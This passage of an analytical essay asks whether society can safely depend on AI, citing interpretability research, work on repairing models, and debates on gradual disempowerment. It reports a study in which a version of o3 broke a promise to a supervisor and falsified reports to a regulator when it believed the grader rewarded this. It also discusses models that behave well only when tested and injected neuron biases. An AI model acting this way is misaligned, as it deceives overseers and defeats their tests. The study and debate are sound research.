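| **Chatbot giving advice** | No | Rarely | No |

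The polyp software is closer to the ammonia catalyst than to the chatbot. If society came to depend only on AI systems like this, the industrial precedent would be fairly good evidence that it could do so safely.

Developers and users of general models keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, years after the models are trained, according to a paper by Elhage and colleagues quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). A company can limit what it asks a model to do, but the model keeps its other abilities.

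Breadth also weakens testing. If a system has passed $n$ independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate $p$ is low enough to satisfy

$$(1-p)^n \geq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model that gives a billion answers a day could still fail 300,000 times a day. The calculation also holds only for requests like those in the tests, just as the earlier safe blasts at Oppau didn't show that dynamite would be safe under different conditions. People keep finding new uses for chatbots, so no fixed set of tests stays representative for long.

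Measurement is the condition that varies most across uses of AI. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof completely, so the opacity of the model that wrote it hardly matters. Investment advice is at the other extreme. The newsletter *It's not you, it's your AI* describes an experiment on five open-weight models in which researchers switched recommendations by changing the activation of a single neuron. This shows that someone can introduce a bias, but it doesn't support the newsletter's conclusion that every language model has biases. A client who read one of the switched recommendations could not tell that anything was wrong with it. To detect the bias, the client would need many recommendations and something to compare them with.

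Chatbots can be inconsistent because they usually choose their words partly at random, and rewording a question can change the answer. Companies also replace their models every few months. Customers can reduce these inconsistencies by turning down the randomness and staying on a fixed version. An AI that pursued its own goals could be inconsistent in a worse way, by behaving well only during tests.

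### How much of a trained network people can explain

Good enough explanations could make up for some of this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. In the autumn of 2026 they were arguing about how much they already understood.

The argument is mostly about neurons. Each neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the model's running state. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the leading theory was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space. From 2023, researchers therefore trained additional models to separate these concepts. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, much of the hope for this approach had faded by 2025.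 Different teams' maps of the concepts in the same model disagreed, and lie detectors and other tools built on those maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the tangle was largely a mistake. The most famous tangled neuron, in an old image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had helped to make it famous, now thinks it responds to V shapes. A revision of 30 October, reported in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. A neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", a combination that looks arbitrary only to someone who hasn't seen the steps.

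Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7% of neurons, but *I Can See Everything* notes that these figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning, which he admits depends on where one sets the threshold.

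Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks he sets it too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Researchers at Anthropic avoided part of the problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the evidence goes beyond matching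 labels to text.

This makes neurons easier to read, but reading one doesn't explain what the model is doing. Somebody who saw only that the neuron had added "John" could not tell a Bible quiz from an attempt to break into an account. To find out, they would have to trace how the neuron combines with many others. Researchers can do this in simple cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task.

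Whole models are much harder to understand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the October essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each word to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could also distinguish text that would make them fire from random passages with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing it from closely similar text would be harder.

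inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, again allowing a 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs goes up by a factor of

$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

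from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Among 286,000 neurons there are some 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs probably don't matter, but nobody can check them all by hand. Nanda has the same worry about combinations. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless by itself, and could still be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another.

The Anthropic work also depends on a tool called the J-lens, which translates a model's internal state into words. The tool accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to a paper on it quoted by Viswanath, an interpretability researcher. In experiments on another model, Viswanath found that the remaining activity also affects behaviour.

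Ertl's explanation became convincing partly because others could use it to predict the output of a real reactor. None of these studies lets anyone predict from a language model's neurons how it will behave in a situation that nobody has tried. Progress is rapid, though, and models may not have to stay this opaque, because their opacity is partly a result of design choices that developers can change. Cammarata found that ordinary changes to the old image model's design made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without making the model larger.

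### Repairing a model that nobody fully understands

People can often fix a system without knowing why it failed by replacing the faulty part. When an ammonia catalyst wears out, the plant's operators load a fresh batch. A company with a faulty AI model can go back to an earlier version or switch to another developer's model. Either remedy fails if the replacement has the same fault, and going back also fails if the earlier version can't do the work that people now rely on.

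The usual alternative is to train the model further on examples of better behaviour, which changes what it does but may leave the cause in place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so an engineer who tested only the models' answers would have thought the repair had worked. Inc. Russia reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most questions whose answers they had once known. Changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the knowledge back.

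Editing a model's weights directly is the closest thing to repairing a machine, and AI has recently begun to do it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small open model at mathematics without training it. Astra found a fault that made the model repeat itself endlessly, and fixed it by changing about 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

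That repair is impressive, but the model already had the ability and the loops were blocking it. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) notes that the same work could not add an ability the model lacked. Maier (2026) also warns that the eight experiments in *Weight-Space Programming* vary in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

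*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five AI models on reading, repairing and building neural networks without ordinary training. The score penalizes side effects, so an edit that causes a 10% drop on a test of other abilities loses a fifth of its marks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1 on repairs. When the network being repaired was a language model, none of the five came close to matching a repair made by training. The three Claude models did about as well as guessing when asked to tell impossible repairs from difficult ones.

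GPT-6.1-sol had the highest repair score, 0.57, but it skipped four tasks about endless loops, the kind of fault that Astra had fixed. Marasini and colleagues also gave zero to any run their monitoring software flagged, pending human review, so the true scores may be higher. More encouragingly, *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) found that a language model could choose effective repairs for faults in controlled experiments. Faults that appear in use are harder to repair because somebody has to notice them first.

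### Which effects matter for dependence

Industrial systems also fail in unforeseen ways. Nobody predicted the Iberian blackout, but investigators found its main causes within a year and Spain changed its rules. Such investigations are slower and less certain when nobody can explain how the system works. The danger is greatest where a failure does serious harm before people can switch to an alternative. For most uses of AI at the end of 2026, people can still switch in time.

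Faults that nobody can repair matter when the available substitutes share them, because restarting or switching then brings the fault back.

Gradual errors are probably the most serious effect, because they give people no occasion to switch. An ammonia catalyst also gets slowly worse over the years, but instruments show the decline while there is time to order a new batch. Suppose instead that a change of camera makes polyp-spotting software slightly less useful, so that doctors find adenomas in 26% of patients instead of 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ in a rate near $p$, a clinic needs about

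$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.27 \times 0.73}{0.02^2} \approx 7{,}900$$

examinations before the change and as many after it. At the pace of the Polish study described earlier, its four clinics together would take between one and three years to do 7,900. Several hundred clinics that pooled their records could do it in a few weeks, and they wouldn't need to know anything about the software's neurons.

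That works because doctors eventually learn whether a growth was an adenoma. Much of the work people ask of general models, such as a legal opinion that nobody challenges or a summary of a report that nobody else reads, has no such result to record. The main check in those cases is to have someone do the same work separately and compare the results. A different model can do some of this, although it may make the same error, and a person can do it only if they have kept the skill.

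## Systems that make decisions and may stop needing people

Checking an AI's work protects people only if somebody can also change what the AI does. The last of the five questions is who steers a system. Residents can vote out the people responsible for a bad water utility, and Spain changed the rules for its power plants after the 2025 blackout. At the end of 2026, people don't obviously have less control over AI than over these systems. Companies choose how to train their models, and in June the US government got two of the best models switched off within hours.

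People who worry about steering mostly have later systems in mind. They say that AI is, or will become, an agent, and that a power station never will. This can mean three different things:

1. AI makes decisions that industrial systems leave to people.
2. AI may pursue goals that its users did not choose.
3. AI may remove the need for human work, on which much of people's influence rests.

Any of these could be true without the others. Machines that follow instructions and have no aims of their own could still put everyone out of work, and a model with an aim nobody intended could be doing an unimportant job.

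### Decisions, and the power to overrule them

Industrial systems already act without human approval. In April 2025, automatic equipment disconnected Spanish solar plants faster than an operator could have reacted. But engineers had set the voltage at which each plant would disconnect, and someone could correct any settings that were wrong. An AI agent told to keep the voltage steady would choose its own steps, including some that nobody had thought of. If it chose badly, there might be no setting to correct, and researchers might not be able to explain the choice.

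Losing a system is worse when people also relied on it to make decisions. When a fertilizer plant stops, farmers still know roughly how much nitrogen their fields need. If an AI had been deciding that for twenty years and then stopped working, they would lose both the system and the ability to judge the amount themselves.

People who hand over decisions usually keep the right to overrule them, but using that right can make the decisions worse. Suppose an AI gets 99% of yes-or-no decisions right, its supervisor gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. The supervisor is right and the AI wrong in $0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.9\%$ of cases, while the AI is right and the supervisor wrong in $0.99 \times 0.10 = 9.9\%$. When they disagree, then, the AI is right eleven times out of twelve. A company whose supervisor always prevailed would do worse than a rival that used the same AI with no supervisor.

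*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) lists this among eight ways people could permanently lose influence even if developers knew how to build AI that always accepts being shut down. Another is that AI becomes so embedded in everything that the losses from shutting it down would be too great, which amounts to irreversible dependence.

However, the calculation counts only mistakes in pursuing an agreed aim. A supervisor also guards against the AI pursuing the wrong aim, in which case its accuracy is not reassuring. Keeping the veto can also reduce accuracy very little. If the supervisor decides only one case in a hundred, overall accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points, which most companies could accept unless those were the cases where mistakes do the most damage.

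### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much control to give AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that if curing cancer meant having to "lose all agency and control", that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

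Neither man named a company, but three days later the news site Axios named Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported a consensus among some employees close to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, and should not fight to keep it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that it trains Claude to preserve it.

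Amodei called the suggestion "absurd" in a post the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes much of it. He wrote that people have always defended autocracy as faster and more decisive than democracy, and that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governance from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often clearly desirable. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* adds that he wants people to still be able to choose to do some things themselves, even when AI is more efficient. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

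Axios stood by its reporting in a follow-up, reposted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). It cited people familiar with the company's discussions, who said the belief was common there, and described a slide from several years ago that set out a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The Straits Times noted that Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders".

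Anonymous sources and an old slide are weak evidence of what a company intends. Someone who predicts that AI will lead may not want it to. All three executives also sell AI, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week earlier.

Amodei's distinction works well for a car but is harder to apply to a government, because much of governing consists of specific tasks, such as assessing a benefit claim, choosing which tax returns to audit or drafting a clause of a bill. A ministry could automate these one at a time, each for a good reason, while the minister went on signing everything. Politicians who sincerely opposed governance by AI could bring it about without ever voting for it. The same difficulty arises inside AI companies. Amodei doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors fully autonomously, but he didn't say how much of the work it could safely do. Anthropic reported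 in its share-sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

### Goals that nobody chose

Handing over decisions is more dangerous if the system has an aim that its users don't share. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that training can produce such an aim. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the model's behaviour doesn't show which of these it has learned.

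The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, according to which the grader preferred one thing and the developers or users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy shows some behaviour at a rate $R_1$, and the second at a rate $R_2$, the gap between them is

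$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

When the behaviour is the one that the first copy's grader prefers, a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Most of the tests were about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Two were about honesty. In one of them, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. Højmark and colleagues gave this test to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

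| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. In the other honesty test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

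The late version of the model had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents. Telling it that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed very little, while telling it that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest. This is encouraging in that its behaviour could be improved. But it kept its promise mainly when the documents indicated that honesty would be rewarded, and people rely on AI in many situations where nobody is grading it.

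The evidence is narrow because it comes from one training run and short programming tasks, and the versions tested had received no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, but on two of the four main tests the increase was small and uncertain. Training on false documents might also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend, and they had to adjust their documents considerably before the method worked reliably. When they checked the method on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, three of the four tests suggested that the model slightly favoured the grader. They also examined two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Cheating raised one model's average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, but the other's only from 2 to 15.

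The study shows that training can produce an aim the developers did not intend. That aim was to get a good mark, which is very different from seeking power, and the study doesn't show how strong unintended aims are in the models people use.

Some industrial products have behaved well only when tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Engineers had written the software on purpose, so there were people to prosecute and code to replace. If a reward-seeking model behaves well only when tested, there may be nobody who knows about the problem and no piece of code to remove.

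This would affect dependence mainly by making it harder for people to choose a safe substitute. They test a new supplier's model before they switch, and a model that has learned to produce what graders rate highly will tend to pass. If rival companies train their models in similar ways, those models may have the same fault.

### Why being needed has protected people

AI could weaken people's influence without having any aims of its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if each AI does what its operators ask. Their reasoning goes like this:

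1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies and governments that insist on using people fall behind those that don't.
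4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. The damage spreads from one system to another. Companies that grow rich from automation, for example, can spend the money on changing laws and opinions.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output and pay for work is about 60%. Most of the money people spend comes from work, so an economy without human workers would also lose most of its human customers unless people got money some other way. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who might refuse an order. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

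David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, summarized its central point to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." That is too strong, since plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. Being needed protects people who can withhold their work.

When British coal miners took industrial action in the winter of 1973–74, the government had to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week, and the prime minister called an election and lost office. Before the miners struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal at the power stations. The country still depended on electricity, but during the strike the stockpiles made it much less dependent on the miners, who gave in after a year.

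A fertilizer company needs workers to run the plant and move the product. It also needs farmers who can pay, and they in turn need customers who can buy food. The company can treat particular customers badly, as Nepal's farmers found in 2026, but it cannot do without customers altogether. Industry took away most farm jobs, but the workers moved to factories and offices that needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, so displaced workers may have no other jobs to move to.

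"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. The first could turn into the second. Suppose, for illustration, that people direct 95% of spending and AI systems 5%, and that people's spending grows by 2% a year and the AI systems' by 20%. After 20 years people spend about 49% more than before, but their share has fallen to 42%. They are better off as long as prices hold. If AI companies' demand for land and energy doubled the cost of food, rent and heating, poorer households would be worse off than before.

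The best evidence that states neglect people they don't need comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with this revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. Qatar's citizens are among the richest people in the world but have little say in how it is run, so they seem comfortable but relatively disempowered. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. The comparison suggests that people can keep political power they already hold, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could win power after they had stopped being useful.

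### Is losing relative power so bad?

Matthew Barnett thinks that humans losing relative power to AIs might not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, he pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. Because the economy grew, aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett expects that humans could likewise trade with AIs, and adds that the AIs' own interests might deserve some weight.

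The history is broadly right for Britain. According to a Macmillan textbook, individual landowning aristocrats suffered little materially, although their class declined. Around 1850, a few thousand of these families still owned most British farmland.

But those families had protection because they owned land that the growing cities needed for food, they dominated Parliament for most of the century, and the businessmen who overtook them also wanted secure property. Russia's aristocrats had much the same kind of wealth and lost nearly all of it after 1917. Most people today own far less than a Victorian landowner, so for them Barnett's argument depends on whether they would get a share of AI's profits. Farm horses, which tractors largely replaced, are a gloomier comparison, but unlike people, they could not own farms or vote.

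Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud asks how kings who in theory owned everything ended up as figureheads. He fears that a small group of humans could own a vast machine economy on paper while producing and deciding nothing, until nobody felt bound to respect their ownership. He says this is not inevitable.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would lose power unless the AI was misaligned. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could also tax whatever AIs earned. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power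 or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that refusing to hand control to AI that was both aligned and more competent "could be a grave mistake".

Davidson's criticism is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it does little to show that people who own no capital would keep theirs. They would depend on a system that a few others steered. According to the paper, taxing AI would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that paid its citizens' whole income would have great power over them, and they would lose the power that comes from funding it.

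Pensioners are some evidence against the worry that people will be treated badly once they are no longer needed. Many get most of their income from the state, and politicians in democracies treat them with great care. But that may be because they vote in large numbers and the workers who pay for them expect to be pensioners one day.

Davidson also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand and fix once it has begun. Waiting is reasonable if people can still act when they notice the problem, but the problem is itself the gradual loss of their ability to act.

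### An old trend or a new one

Industrial societies already contain powerful agents whose goals nobody exactly chose. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Dominic Leggett that describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Such agents act through industrial systems, as governments did when they held back fertilizer exports in 2026. The company that owns a power station can also lobby for the station's use, which the station can't do itself.

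David Manheim objected in a comment on GideonF's post that even a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably get a company to switch off a data centre. He argued that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and he thought that AI had little to do with this so far.

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, partly agreed, saying that gradual disempowerment can be seen as a continuation of historical trends. He pointed to algorithmic trading and marketing as older technologies that turn money into influence, but added that his co-author Duvenaud would stress how much changes once humans become redundant.

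If Krueger is right, the history of regulating companies is a fair guide to what works. But if Duvenaud is right, that history leaves out the decisive change, because every corporation and government so far has relied on people who could strike, resign or talk to a newspaper. Both could be right, since the trend could be old and its limits could still disappear.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. People losing their livelihoods might well interrupt it, by voting or by sabotage. AI also relies on the industrial systems described earlier, and people still work in the power stations and throughout the chip supply chain.

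### When agency makes a difference in kind

AI differs in degree from earlier industrial systems in its ability to make decisions. Relays and autopilots have made decisions for decades, and people can accept this as long as they can check the important ones and overrule them without unacceptable consequences.

Goals that nobody chose would make dependence on AI different in kind from dependence on industrial systems if tests failed to reveal those goals and the available substitutes had them too. People would then have no reliable way to find a safe replacement, and an AI whose goals included staying in use might work against their attempts to stop using it. Industrial equipment has no such goals. The reward-seeking study makes it more plausible that tests would miss these goals, but nobody has shown that both conditions hold for the models in use at the end of 2026.

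Systems that no longer needed human workers would also differ in kind from earlier industrial systems, even if the AI had no faults. Human work would become fully unnecessary only when machines could maintain and replace all the equipment involved, including the chips, transformers and mines. Most people would lose their leverage long before that. If AI still needed only some chip engineers and electricians, they could stop the whole system by striking, but a strike by a billion other workers would not disrupt it. Those other workers would have to rely on what they owned and on their votes, so it matters whether they secure a share of AI's profits while employers and governments still need them.
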